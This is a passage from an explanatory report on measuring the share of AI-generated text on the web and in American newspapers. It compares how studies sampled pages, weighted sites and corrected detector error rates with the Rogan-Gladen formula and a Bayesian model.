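Trackers could measure their reviewers' accuracy without revealing their lists. They could have two analysts separately review the same 200 candidates, including some sites known to be human-written and some AI sites made for the test, as He and Govindan did for their classifier. The trackers would then publish how often the analysts agreed and how many of the known sites they got wrong.

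## Choosing which pages and sites to sample

Every source of pages available to researchers leaves out part of the web. Studies of AI text have used fixed lists of news outlets, Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and newly published articles. The choice of pages can greatly change the result. Pew Research Center got AI shares of 10% and 35% from the same crawl with the same detector by counting different pages.

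### An audit of American newspapers

Russell and colleagues started from an online directory of 6,175 American newspapers. They removed papers whose sites didn't load or had no working RSS feed, a file that lists a site's latest articles. That left 1,528 papers. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each feed. For some large papers, including the Washington Post, they took articles from a newspaper database instead. In total they ran 186,507 articles through Pangram.

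Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly machine-written. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, but the researchers had circulation data for only about half of the newspapers, and most of it dated from 2019. Rates also varied by state, from 2.9% in New Hampshire to 16.5% in Maryland.

The biggest contrast was between languages, with Pangram flagging 31% of non-English articles but only 8% of English ones. Non-English articles, most of them Spanish, made up roughly 5% of the sample and a sixth of the flagged articles. To test whether machine translation of human reporting could explain the difference, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram on them again. Translation caused Pangram to miss AI use far more often than it caused Pangram to flag human writing, so it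 is unlikely to explain the 31%, although the researchers tried only one translation model.

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI and two prohibited its use.

Results also depended on which section of a newspaper the researchers sampled. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, and 0.7% of their other articles. Guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, accounted for much of the difference. Among the 44,803 opinion articles the researchers collected from the three newspapers, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

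A few papers that use AI heavily raise the average for small papers. The mean flagged share at papers with a circulation below 100,000 was 8.5%, but the median was only 2.9%, and at least one paper reached 100%. The researchers concluded that the Argonaut was an entirely machine-written newspaper with invented reporters, so the directory included at least one site that looks like a content farm.

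The audit is good evidence about newspapers with working feeds, but weaker evidence about American newspapers in general, because three quarters of the papers in the directory dropped out before testing began. Papers without a feed may use AI less because they can't afford to experiment with it, or more because they need it to save money.

### Earlier studies of known outlets

Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, followed a fixed list of 3,074 news sites before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They drew the list from earlier research and from Media Bias Fact Check, which rates news outlets. They classed 2,015 of the sites as mainstream and 1,059 as misinformation. Every day from January 2022 to May 2023, they collected new English articles of at least 1,000 characters, 15.46 million in all, which they tested with a detector they had trained.

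| | January 2022 | May 2023 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream sites | 0.88% | 1.39% | 57% |
| Misinformation sites | 0.39% | 2.22% | 474% |

The increases look dramatic because both groups started so low. The flagged share rose by about half a percentage point on mainstream sites and by less than two points on misinformation sites. Hanley and Durumeric also set their threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written articles in one test. The January 2022 figures could therefore be mostly false alarms and templated reports, so a growth rate calculated from them means little. For example, the detector flagged 42.5% of that month's articles on opensecrets.org, ten months before ChatGPT came out.

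The rise in percentage points is more reliable, and it was largest in the least popular group of sites, where the flagged share rose by 3.4 points on misinformation sites and 2.1 points on mainstream ones. In the most popular group, it rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively.

In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 25 well-known national, local and college outlets and added a sample of American local media. They tested about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted one as AI-generated if at least two of three detectors flagged it. The AI-generated share at local outlets rose about tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, but it started close to zero, and the sample of local opinion articles was small, with 740 for 2024.

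### Why these lists miss new farms

A sample drawn from a list of news outlets misses new content farms until somebody recognises them as news outlets and adds them to the list. Suppose that 3,000 listed outlets publish a million articles a month, of which 2% are machine-written. If 500 new farms then publish another million a month, all machine-written, the true share rises to 51%, but a researcher who samples only from the list still reports 2%.

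Updating the list more often would help only a little, because people who compile newspaper directories try to keep fake newspapers out. The farms a count needs to include are therefore the sites least likely to be listed. The Argonaut shows that some get in anyway, but nobody can estimate the total number of farms from the few listed by mistake.

Fixed lists are better for measuring whether existing sites, such as established newspapers, are adopting AI. Hanley and Durumeric followed the same sites throughout, so new sites couldn't have caused the rise they measured.

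### Archives of the open web

Researchers draw pages from a web archive to find sites that nobody has listed. Common Crawl publishes an index of every page in each crawl, so researchers can pick pages at random and know each page's chance of selection. Visokay and colleagues give this as their main reason for using it. The alternative is the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of webpages, including pages their owners have since deleted.

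Both archives depend on crawlers, which many publishers now block. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with the file, 60% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites restricted major crawlers such as Common Crawl's CCBot.

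Like the paywall in the ten-site web, this kind of blocking raises the machine-written share in the archive even if no one publishes anything new. Blocking has also grown in the same years as AI text, with the share of reputable sites that block at least one AI crawler rising from 23% to nearly 60% by early 2025. Some of the growth in estimates based on Common Crawl may therefore come from the archive losing human writing.

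Crawlers also miss most of what people read in apps or after logging in, such as posts in private Facebook groups. Some of that text is machine-written too, so the effect on estimates for all online text is unclear. But content farms need visitors from search engines and recommendation feeds, so they have a strong reason to keep their pages public. They are probably more common in a public crawl than in online text as a whole.

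Deleted pages can bias estimates when researchers use a recent crawl to study earlier years. Suppose half of the articles published in one month of 2023 were machine-written, and by 2026 half of the machine-written articles and a fifth of the human-written ones have disappeared. A researcher who samples the remaining articles will estimate that month's machine-written share at about 38%. If farms disappear faster than other sites, estimates of the machine-written share will be too low for older months, and the rise since then will look too steep. Using the Internet Archive's copies reduces this problem, because a page stays in the archive after its owner removes it. The archive still misses pages that disappeared before its crawler could copy them.

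### Five surveys of the open web

The best-known estimates for the open web all cover English pages only.

| Survey | Pages sampled | Number | Detector and threshold | Share counted as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, 2025 | Articles in Common Crawl dated January 2020 to May 2025 | 43,000 | Surfer; over 50% of the text | More than half in November 2024 |
| Graphite, 2026 | Articles in Common Crawl dated January 2020 to March 2026 | 55,400 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks; mostly AI | 49.9% in early 2026 |
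| Ahrefs, 2025 | Pages that Ahrefs' crawler first found in April 2025, one per domain | 900,000 | Ahrefs' own; any AI text | 74.2% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, 2026 | Pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025, one per site | Target of 10,000 a month | Pangram 3; AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | All pages in 49 Common Crawl crawls, 2021 to 2026 | 490,000 | Open Pangram; a score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10% in July 2026; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |

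Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results and chatbot answers. Its first report, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, received wide attention for the claim in its title. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gave the report's sample size as 65,000 pages, but Graphite now gives it as 43,000.

Graphite has since replaced that report with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The new figures average 3.3 percentage points lower, which the company attributes to using three detectors instead of one. Deleted pages could also have contributed, because the second sample seems to come from pages that were still online in March 2026. Graphite changed the sample and the detectors together, so we can't tell from its results how much each change contributed.

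According to the second report, the AI share has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) described its growth as stalled. Graphite's quarterly figures include 49.6% for the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% for the last quarter of that year and 49.9% for early 2026. About 39,700 of the sampled articles date from after ChatGPT's launch, or roughly 3,000 a quarter, which gives a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Chance could easily produce the small movements around 50%, but the share could also be rising by a point or two a year, too slowly for samples of this size to show clearly.

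Ahrefs, which also sells to search marketers, was about to release its detector as a product when Law published the 74.2% figure. With 900,000 pages, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.1 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't reduce the detector's errors. Law published no false-positive rate for webpages. A rule that counts any AI text is especially prone to false positives, much like a rule that flags a whole site because of one page.

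The survey based on the Internet Archive is by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Two of the four researchers work at the Archive. They took these steps:

1. They grouped web addresses by the month in which the Archive first saved them, with a target of 10,000 addresses a month.
2. They allowed only one address per site and dropped addresses with many subfolders.
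3. They retrieved the oldest saved copy of each page and extracted its main text.
4. They kept the longest paragraph, provided that it was in English and had at least 100 words.
5. They ran that paragraph through Pangram 3.

The oldest copy is a good choice because later edits can't affect it. Pangram gave the study a research grant to use its detector. The researchers say they applied for the grant only after choosing the detector.

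Pew Research Center drew 10,000 random pages from each crawl, so sampling adds only about 0.6 points of uncertainty to its 10% figure. A random sample of this size is less useful for small parts of the web. In samples from 2026, Pew found AI text on about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .gov pages, but the .gov figure comes from just 669 pages, of which the detector flagged about five.

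### New pages and old ones

The largest gap in the table comes from differences in when the pages were published. Pew's 10% describes the English pages that existed in July 2026, including many from before ChatGPT. Pew's 35% and the other surveys' figures are meant to describe newly published pages.

The machine-written share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new pages has levelled off. Suppose a web has 1,000 pages, 100 of them machine-written. Each year its users add 200 pages, half of them machine-written, and delete none. The machine-written share of new pages stays at 50%, but the share of all pages rises from 10% to 17% after one year and 21% after two. Graphite's plateau is therefore compatible with the continued rise in Pew's samples.

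The two figures of 35% cover different periods, so they agree less than they seem to, although Pew describes the results as comparable. Pew's figure covers everything published between December 2022 and July 2026 that still had a date and was still online. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers pages first archived around the middle of 2025. In their data, the share was near zero in late 2022. If it rose steadily to 35%, the average for the period up to mid-2025 would have been about 17%. Pew's period includes another year of AI writing, which would raise its average, but the match is still partly a coincidence.

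### Any AI text or mostly AI text

Ahrefs and Graphite both studied new pages in the first half of 2025. Ahrefs reported that 74% contained at least some AI text, while Graphite reported that about 50% of articles were mostly AI. These different definitions explain part of the gap.

Law's breakdown of the Ahrefs data allows a stricter rule that counts only pages with more than half AI text. It gives 2.5% of pages as purely AI, 15.5% as 71–99% AI and 20.5% as 41–70% AI. It is unclear whether the last two are shares of all pages or only of mixed pages, but either way, between 14% and 39% of pages have more than half AI text. Ahrefs reported a higher figure than Graphite, but would have reported a lower one with a rule similar to Graphite's.

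The remaining difference probably comes from the kinds of page sampled. Ahrefs took any page on a site, which could be a contact page or a product listing. Graphite took only articles with a publication date and "article" markup, code that tells search engines what a page contains. Site owners who care about search rankings have the most reason to add this markup and also have good reason to try cheap AI text. Graphite's 50% is best read as a figure for articles with this markup rather than for everything people publish.

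The detectors also differ in how much mixed text they find. Ahrefs' detector classed 71.7% of pages as mixed. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of articles and GPTZero labelled 6.4% mixed. Differences between the samples can hardly explain a gap that large, so the 74% figure reflects how Ahrefs' detector treats partly flagged pages more than how often people use chatbots.

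### Unreliable dates

Researchers have no direct record of when a page went online. Graphite and Pew rely on the date in the page's code, Ahrefs uses the day its crawler first found the page, and Dolezal and colleagues use the day of the first archived copy. A crawler can find a ten-year-old page for the first time in April 2025, so the last two methods count some old pages as new. Because most old pages are human-written, this error lowers the estimated AI share of new pages.

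Dates in the code have a different weakness, which is that most pages don't have one, and a rough calculation suggests that the pages that do aren't typical. If 35% of all newer pages contained AI text, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of older ones, newer pages would have to make up about a quarter of the crawl to give an overall figure of 10%. If they made up half of it, only 19% of them would contain AI text. Pages with dates are often news stories and blog posts, which are easier to generate with a language model than forum threads.

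Owners can also change a page without changing its date. Graphite tested 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's launch, and its three detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. Graphite treats all of these as false positives. But Visokay and colleagues found that a newer version of Pangram flagged only 0.01% of pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. A likely explanation is that some of Graphite's "old" articles contain AI text that their owners added later. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who seems to have changed the dates too, republishing stories from 2021 in AI-assisted versions.

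A saved copy is the safest evidence of a page's age. A researcher could compare each page's stated date with the date of its first copy in the Internet Archive and discard pages where the two differ by more than, say, a month. This would shrink the sample and favour sites that the Archive visits often.

### Short pages and other languages

Detectors need a reasonable amount of text, so most researchers set a minimum length. Visokay and colleagues require 500 characters of main text, which excludes 42% of Common Crawl's captures. Graphite requires 100 words, and DeGenTWeb requires 15 pages of prose from each site.

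Dolezal and colleagues required each page to have a paragraph of at least 100 words. This may exclude a lot of news, because reporters and the farms that imitate them often write paragraphs of one or two sentences. The researchers also dropped addresses with more than three parts after the domain name, which excludes a common format for news and blog posts, /2025/03/14/title, because it has four. Their 35% may be a fair estimate for simple business sites and other pages with few subfolders, but it is a weak guide to news farms.

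Pew gave the detector all the text on each page, which usually includes menus and footers as well as the article. A short machine-written article surrounded by ordinary menu text may score below the threshold, so how the researchers prepared the text could explain some of the gap between Pew's 10% and the higher estimates.

All five surveys excluded languages other than English, so none covers the French farms on Manach's list. This leaves out much of the web, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 36% of pages with enough text are entirely in English and another 25% mix English with another language. They put the AI share at 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English, so an English sample overstates the share for the web as a whole. Among American newspapers the difference is reversed, with 8% for English and 31% for other languages. Researchers therefore can't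 use one standard adjustment to correct an English estimate for other languages.

### Weighting by page or by site

Once researchers have a source of pages, they must decide how much each site should count. They can give every page an equal chance of selection, in which case big sites dominate, or they can give every site the same weight. Take a web of four sites:

| Site | Pages | Machine-written pages | Share of the site |
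|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 9,000 | 9,000 | 100% |
| Newspaper | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Hobby site | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Chess club | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **9,090** | |

If every page counts equally, the machine-written share is 9,090 out of 10,000, or 91%. If every site counts equally, it is the average of the four sites' shares (100%, 10%, 0% and 0%), or 27.5%. The per-site figure would be higher if the largest site were a hand-written encyclopedia and the other three were small machine-written shops.

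Graphite and Pew weighted every page equally. Ahrefs, like Dolezal and colleagues, sampled one page per site, so a farm with 26,000 posts counted no more than a dentist's site with 15. The figures from these two studies describe the average site's pages, and a large farm has little effect on them unless its operator spreads the posts over many domains.

The newspaper audit shows how much weighting can matter. When every article counts equally, smaller papers used AI in 9.3% of articles and large papers in 1.7%, a ratio of 5.5. The ratio falls to 1.7 (8.5% against 5.0%) if each paper gets equal weight instead. The large papers that published the most articles evidently used little AI, while some that published fewer used more. Only about 26 large papers had known circulation, so one or two unusual ones could noticeably shift their average.

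Weighting every page equally suits questions about the text itself, such as what future language models will learn from. Weighting every site equally comes closer to measuring how many publishers have turned to AI, although one owner may run hundreds of sites. A researcher can calculate both figures from a single sample of pages by recording how many pages each sampled page's site has. For the site figure, the researcher divides each page's weight by that number. The results for small sites then depend on very few pages. In a random sample of 500 pages from the four-site web, about three would come from the hobby site and two from the chess club, and those five pages would carry half the weight.

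## Correcting the flagged share for detector errors

Pew Research Center's 10% and the Internet Archive survey's 35% are both flagged shares, not corrected for detector errors. A researcher who knows the detector's false positive and false negative rates can estimate prevalence with simple algebra, but measuring those rates on real webpages is much harder. Visokay and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt so far, and their result depends more on a few assumptions than on their very large sample.

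### Wrong flags when AI text is rare

In an example from He, Govindan and colleagues, who built DeGenTWeb, 5% of sites are AI-dominant, and a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the human-written sites. Out of 1,000 sites, it correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 950, or 9.5. Even with this low error rate, about one in six flagged sites is a mistake.

The proportion of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI-dominant sites are. Half of the flags would be wrong if these sites made up 1% of all sites, compared with 3% if they made up 25%. At DeGenTWeb's false-positive rate of 0.12%, about 2% of the flags in the original example would be wrong.

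A researcher estimating prevalence only needs to know how many flags are wrong, but a tracker has to find out which ones, because each flag is an accusation against a particular site.

### The standard correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease, and derives a correction.

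For webpages, the flagged share has two parts, the machine-written pages that the detector catches and the human-written pages that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the ten-site web, the detector flagged 22% of pages. Its sensitivity was 90% and its false-positive rate was 5%, so the formula gives 0.17 / 0.85, or 20%, which is the true share.

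Real detectors miss more. Suppose Open Pangram flags 25% of a sample of English pages. With its benchmark sensitivity of 72.5% and the 4.5% false-positive rate that Visokay and colleagues measured on old English-only pages, the estimate is

(0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.205 / 0.68, or about 30%.

The flagged share is too low here because the detector misses more pages than it wrongly flags. Subtracting only the false-positive rate would give 20.5%, which is a safe minimum but doesn't account for the missed pages.

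The corrected share depends heavily on the error rates used. Visokay and colleagues left out EditLens's own test data because those data would inflate the sensitivity to 89.9% and lower the estimate from 30% to 24%.

A weak detector also magnifies other errors, because the formula divides by the gap between the detector's sensitivity and its false positive rate. With a gap of 0.68, an error of one point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.5 points in the estimate. Open Pangram's sensitivity for non-English text is 36.3%, so the gap is at most 0.363 and the same error becomes at least 2.8 points. If the two rates are equal, the detector flags human and machine text equally often, and its results contain no information about prevalence.

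### Three sources of uncertainty

The error rates are themselves estimates from test samples. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula for the resulting uncertainty:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + S(1 − S)p²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − p)²/r] / (S − f)²

Here F is the flagged share, S the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the corrected prevalence. The survey covers n pages, and the researchers tested the detector on m machine-written texts and r human-written ones.

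Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to rapid HIV test results from 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve women, or 5.3%, tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with almost any prevalence below 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the last of the three terms, because the study that measured the test's false-positive rate included only 32 women without HIV.

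Web surveys usually have plenty of pages but few known machine-written texts for testing the detector. Suppose a detector flags 25% of a sample of 10,000 pages, and its false-positive rate was measured on 20,000 old pages but its sensitivity on only 400 machine-written texts. The margin of error for the corrected share is about 2.3 percentage points either way. Raising the sample to a million pages reduces it only to 2.0 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 texts. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) makes the same point about antibody surveys, where evaluating the test more thoroughly can be a better use of extra effort than sampling more people.

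### When the answer is negative

On old bilingual pages, which mix English with another language, Open Pangram's false-positive rate was 28.5%. If it flagged 25% of newer bilingual pages, the formula would give

(0.25 − 0.285) / (0.725 − 0.285) = −0.035 / 0.44, or about −8%.

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. Some researchers replace a negative result with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrects a language model's judgements about whether peer reviewers had made similar points. This is reasonable if the result is only slightly negative, because chance can easily produce one when prevalence is near zero. But a result of −8% from a large sample suggests that at least one of the error rates is wrong for the surveyed pages.

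Using one error rate for every kind of page can also produce a plausible but badly wrong estimate. Suppose 30% of English-only pages and 20% of bilingual pages contain AI text. At the rates above, Open Pangram would flag 25% of the English-only pages and 37% of the bilingual ones, so AI text would wrongly seem more common on bilingual pages. Correcting the bilingual figure with the English-only false-positive rate would increase the error by raising the estimate to 48%. Researchers therefore need a separate false-positive rate for each kind of page they compare.

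### Old pages as a control

Researchers can measure false positives on text written before capable language models existed, because nearly every flag on such text must be wrong. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applies this check to computer science papers. One of its two detection methods estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection from the adjectives in it. For papers from 2020 to 2022, the estimate was 13.1% among review papers and 1.9% among others.

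After correction, Elazar and Antoniak's estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for the rest. These imply uncorrected figures of about 32% and 16%, so false positives accounted for more than half of the apparent gap between the two kinds of paper. They assumed the method missed nothing, so their corrected figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

Visokay and colleagues applied the idea to the web, using 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before January 2022 as their control. Pages in these snapshots come from the same archive as the later ones and have the same kind of clutter. There are also enough of them to measure false positives separately for many kinds of page.

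| Old English-only pages | Wrongly flagged by Open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The two detectors misclassify different pages. A survey that used only Binoculars would overstate AI text on university sites compared with commercial ones, and one that used only Open Pangram would do the reverse.

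The rates also depend on how researchers use the detector. Pew Research Center ran the same Open Pangram model on pages from 2021 and 2022, and it flagged only about 1% of them. Pew gave the model the full text of each page rather than the extracted main text, and chose its threshold to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. A false-positive rate from one study therefore can't be used to correct another, even if both use the same software.

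The control uses old pages, so it can't measure how much machine text a detector misses or whether the detector's false-positive rate has changed since 2021. If people have picked up phrases from chatbots, for instance, a detector may now wrongly flag more of their writing.

### Five million pages

Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. They divided the domains in each snapshot into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for domains with links from many other well-linked domains. The top tier contains about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The lowest tier contains 90% of all domains. The bottom two tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

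They sampled about 20,000 domains from each snapshot, including every domain in the top tier, then picked pages at random within each domain. This produced about 72,000 pages per snapshot and 5,118,347 in all, from 505,974 domains. A simple random sample of the same size would have included too few pages from the centre of the web to compare them reliably with the rest.

The sample doesn't resemble the web. Top-tier pages made up 19% of the English-only pages in the control sample but make up only about 4% of eligible pages, meaning pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The researchers corrected for this with **poststratification**, which gives each group of pages its true weight. For example, suppose half of a sample is central pages with an AI share of 12% and half is edge pages with a share of 28%. The plain average is 20%, but if central pages are only a tenth of the web, the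 correct figure is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 28%, or 26.4%.

### The model

The researchers sorted the pages into cells by language group, length band, PageRank tier and type of domain ending, such as .com or .gov. Within one snapshot, every page in a cell has the same probability θ of containing text that a language model wrote or edited.

Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored every page with some English. Each page scored by both therefore has one of four results. The probability that Open Pangram flags a page and Binoculars doesn't is

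θ × s₁ × (1 − s₂) + (1 − θ) × f₁ × (1 − f₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two detectors' sensitivities and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. The part before the plus sign covers pages with AI text, which Open Pangram catches and Binoculars misses. The rest covers human-written pages, which only Open Pangram wrongly flags. The other three results have similar formulas. With a single detector, the probability of a flag is θ × s + (1 − θ) × f, which is the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction.

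A second equation links the cells:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = baseline + tier + domain ending + length + language + change over time

Some cells contain too few pages to give a stable estimate on their own. With the equation, the estimate for a cell of short .edu pages, for example, also uses data from other .edu pages and other short pages.

The researchers used a Bayesian model, so they began with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and updated it with the data. Their prior for the AI share in the first snapshot centred on 1%. They used the old pages to estimate the false positive rate and benchmarks to estimate sensitivity. They also allowed each error rate to shift once after the control period, since detectors may perform differently on newer pages.

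The result is 8,000 sets of values for prevalence and the error rates, all reasonably consistent with the data. Visokay and colleagues calculated the reweighted AI share for each set. Their estimate is the average of these shares, and the credible interval covers the middle 95% of them.

### About one eligible page in four

The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6% of eligible pages, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The last column of the table shows what each group's share would be if it had the same mix of other characteristics as its comparison groups.

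| Group of pages, August 2026 | Estimated AI share | 95% interval | Share with a common mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% | 11.2–11.9% | 11.1% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% | 26.5–28.4% | 26.7% |
| English only | 32.8% | 32.2–33.4% | 32.5% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 19.3–21.0% | 21.4% |
| No English | 17.0% | 15.4–18.4% | 16.8% |
| .com | 29.5% | 28.7–30.2% | 26.4% |
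| .gov | 5.8% | – | 7.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% | 29.2–31.1% | 29.4% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% | 14.7–15.8% | 15.7% |

The differences between domains mostly remain after the adjustment, so the larger proportion of English pages on .com doesn't fully explain its higher share of AI text. The adjusted .gov figure is uncertain because most combinations of language, length and tier never occur on .gov sites, so the model has to predict the share for them. The gap between long and short pages may be smaller than estimated. Detectors miss more AI text on short pages, but the model uses the same detector sensitivity for all lengths, so it probably underestimates the share on short pages.

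The two least central tiers accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021, but they also hold 70.5% of eligible pages. The 79% figure is weak evidence about content farms, because these tiers include millions of ordinary small businesses and the study counts AI-edited text.

Growth in the share has sped up, from an average of 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year between then and August 2026. Growth also sped up in Pew Research Center's uncorrected figures for .com pages, which rose by 1.7 points between early 2024 and early 2025 and by 3.9 points over the following year.

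The acceleration is hard to reconcile with Graphite's finding that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. If that share were constant for all new pages and the web grew steadily, the AI share of all pages would rise more slowly each year. Owners may be adding pages faster or rewriting old ones, or AI text may be spreading on pages that Graphite doesn't count as articles. Open Pangram, the detector used in both the Pew study and the one by Visokay and colleagues, may also produce more false positives now than it did before.

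The gap between 24% and Pew's 10% is also only partly explained. Unlike Pew, Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little main text. They calculate that without this filter, Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, still more than Pew found. Pew's different threshold and text preparation may account for the rest.

### Which way the errors push

**Sensitivity in English.** The benchmarks behind the 72.5% figure contain mostly text from 2023-era models. If Open Pangram catches a smaller share of text from newer models, the true AI share is higher than the estimate. But its makers trained it on output from 2025 models, and it caught 94% of a set of texts that people had written with current models. Its sensitivity on recent pages could therefore also be higher than 72.5%.

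The fitted model is much closer to the optimistic view of the detector's sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues report the gap between Open Pangram's sensitivity and its false-positive rate for each cell, and for some English pages it reaches 0.97. Sensitivity for those pages must therefore be at least 97% in the control period, and it falls to about 93% after the shift the model allows. If the true sensitivity were 72.5%, the Rogan-Gladen formula would put the AI-generated share of English-only pages above 40%, not at 32.8%. Changing the sensitivity assumption could probably raise the estimate more than changing any other.

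The detector's benchmark sensitivity on non-English pages is 36.3%, but more than half of those pages are in languages that none of the researchers' test sets covered. Visokay and colleagues regard 36.3% as a minimum. If the detector catches more than that, a correction that uses 36.3% adds too many missed pages and overestimates the share of AI-generated pages. The model's shift already raises the sensitivity to about 55% for recent pages, though nobody has checked whether that is right.

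The 17.0% estimate for non-English pages is therefore much less certain than its interval suggests. Other versions of the model that allow both a shift in error rates and a trend over time give estimates between 13.3% and 18.4%, and a version with fixed error rates gives 22.3%. The share was clearly higher for English-only pages in every version.

Binoculars, the second detector, was meant as an independent check, but it barely distinguishes AI text from human writing on real webpages. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots. The model estimate of Binoculars' sensitivity in the control period is 4.6%, close to its false-positive rate of about 3%. In benchmarks, however, it caught 36% to 73% of the machine text.

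The detectors may disagree because Binoculars misses most modern AI text, as it did on the newer Wix sites, in which case Open Pangram's flags can still be right. Alternatively, many of Open Pangram's flags may be wrong, which would make the estimate too high. The Wix test makes the first explanation more likely, but either way the study depends almost entirely on one detector.

The two detectors also tend to miss the same AI text in benchmarks, but the model treats their misses as independent. It therefore gives two negative results too much weight as evidence of human writing. Visokay and colleagues say this biases the estimate downwards, though they haven't measured by how much.

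The researchers assume that there was almost no AI text on the web before 2022, but they don't constrain the model to match that assumption. It estimates an AI share of about 2% in December 2021, and up to 4.9% in one tier in 2019. Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 pages from those years, so most of this estimated AI text probably doesn't exist. The model apparently counts some false positives as AI text. If it does the same with recent pages, the 23.6% figure is one or two percentage points too high.

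### Why the interval is too narrow

Pages on the same domain often share an author, a template and a policy on AI, so ten pages from one site provide less information than ten pages from ten sites. The model does not adjust for this similarity beyond what tier, language, length and domain ending explain, because adding a separate effect for each of half a million domains would have made the calculation impractical.

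Treating pages on the same domain as independent probably has little effect on the estimate, but it makes the interval too narrow. Each snapshot averages about 3.6 sampled pages per domain. If pages on the same domain had a correlation of 0.5, the sampling variance would be 1 + 2.6 × 0.5 = 2.3 times as large, and that part of the margin of error would be about 1.5 times as wide. Domains with many sampled pages would widen it further.

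*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* allows for such clusters more simply. It resamples whole papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's comparisons together. Each time, it also draws new values for the error rates and repeats the Rogan-Gladen correction. A web survey could do the same with whole domains.

A larger problem is that the interval assumes the model is right. Visokay and colleagues tried 16 other versions of it. The 14 that kept both the shift in error rates and the trend over time gave estimates from 22.3% to 24.2%. Without the shift, the estimate rose to 27.7%, although that version fitted the data much worse.

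The most worrying result came from a pilot on part of the data, in which the researchers let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead of shifting once. The estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they couldn't tell from the data whether this version or the original was right. A detector may flag more pages each year because AI text is spreading or because false positives are becoming more common, and the control pages can't show which because they end in 2021.

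Pew's work is some evidence against a large rise in false positives. Pew ran 62,370 pages from seven snapshots through both Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Some of the largest differences were in snapshots from before ChatGPT, where Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages and Pangram 3.3 almost none. If Open Pangram's false positives had multiplied since then, the gap should have grown in newer snapshots. This isn't conclusive, because the same company made both detectors and Pew prepared the text differently, but it makes an answer near 9% hard to believe. A range of about 20% to 30% is easier to defend than 22.9% to 24.4%.

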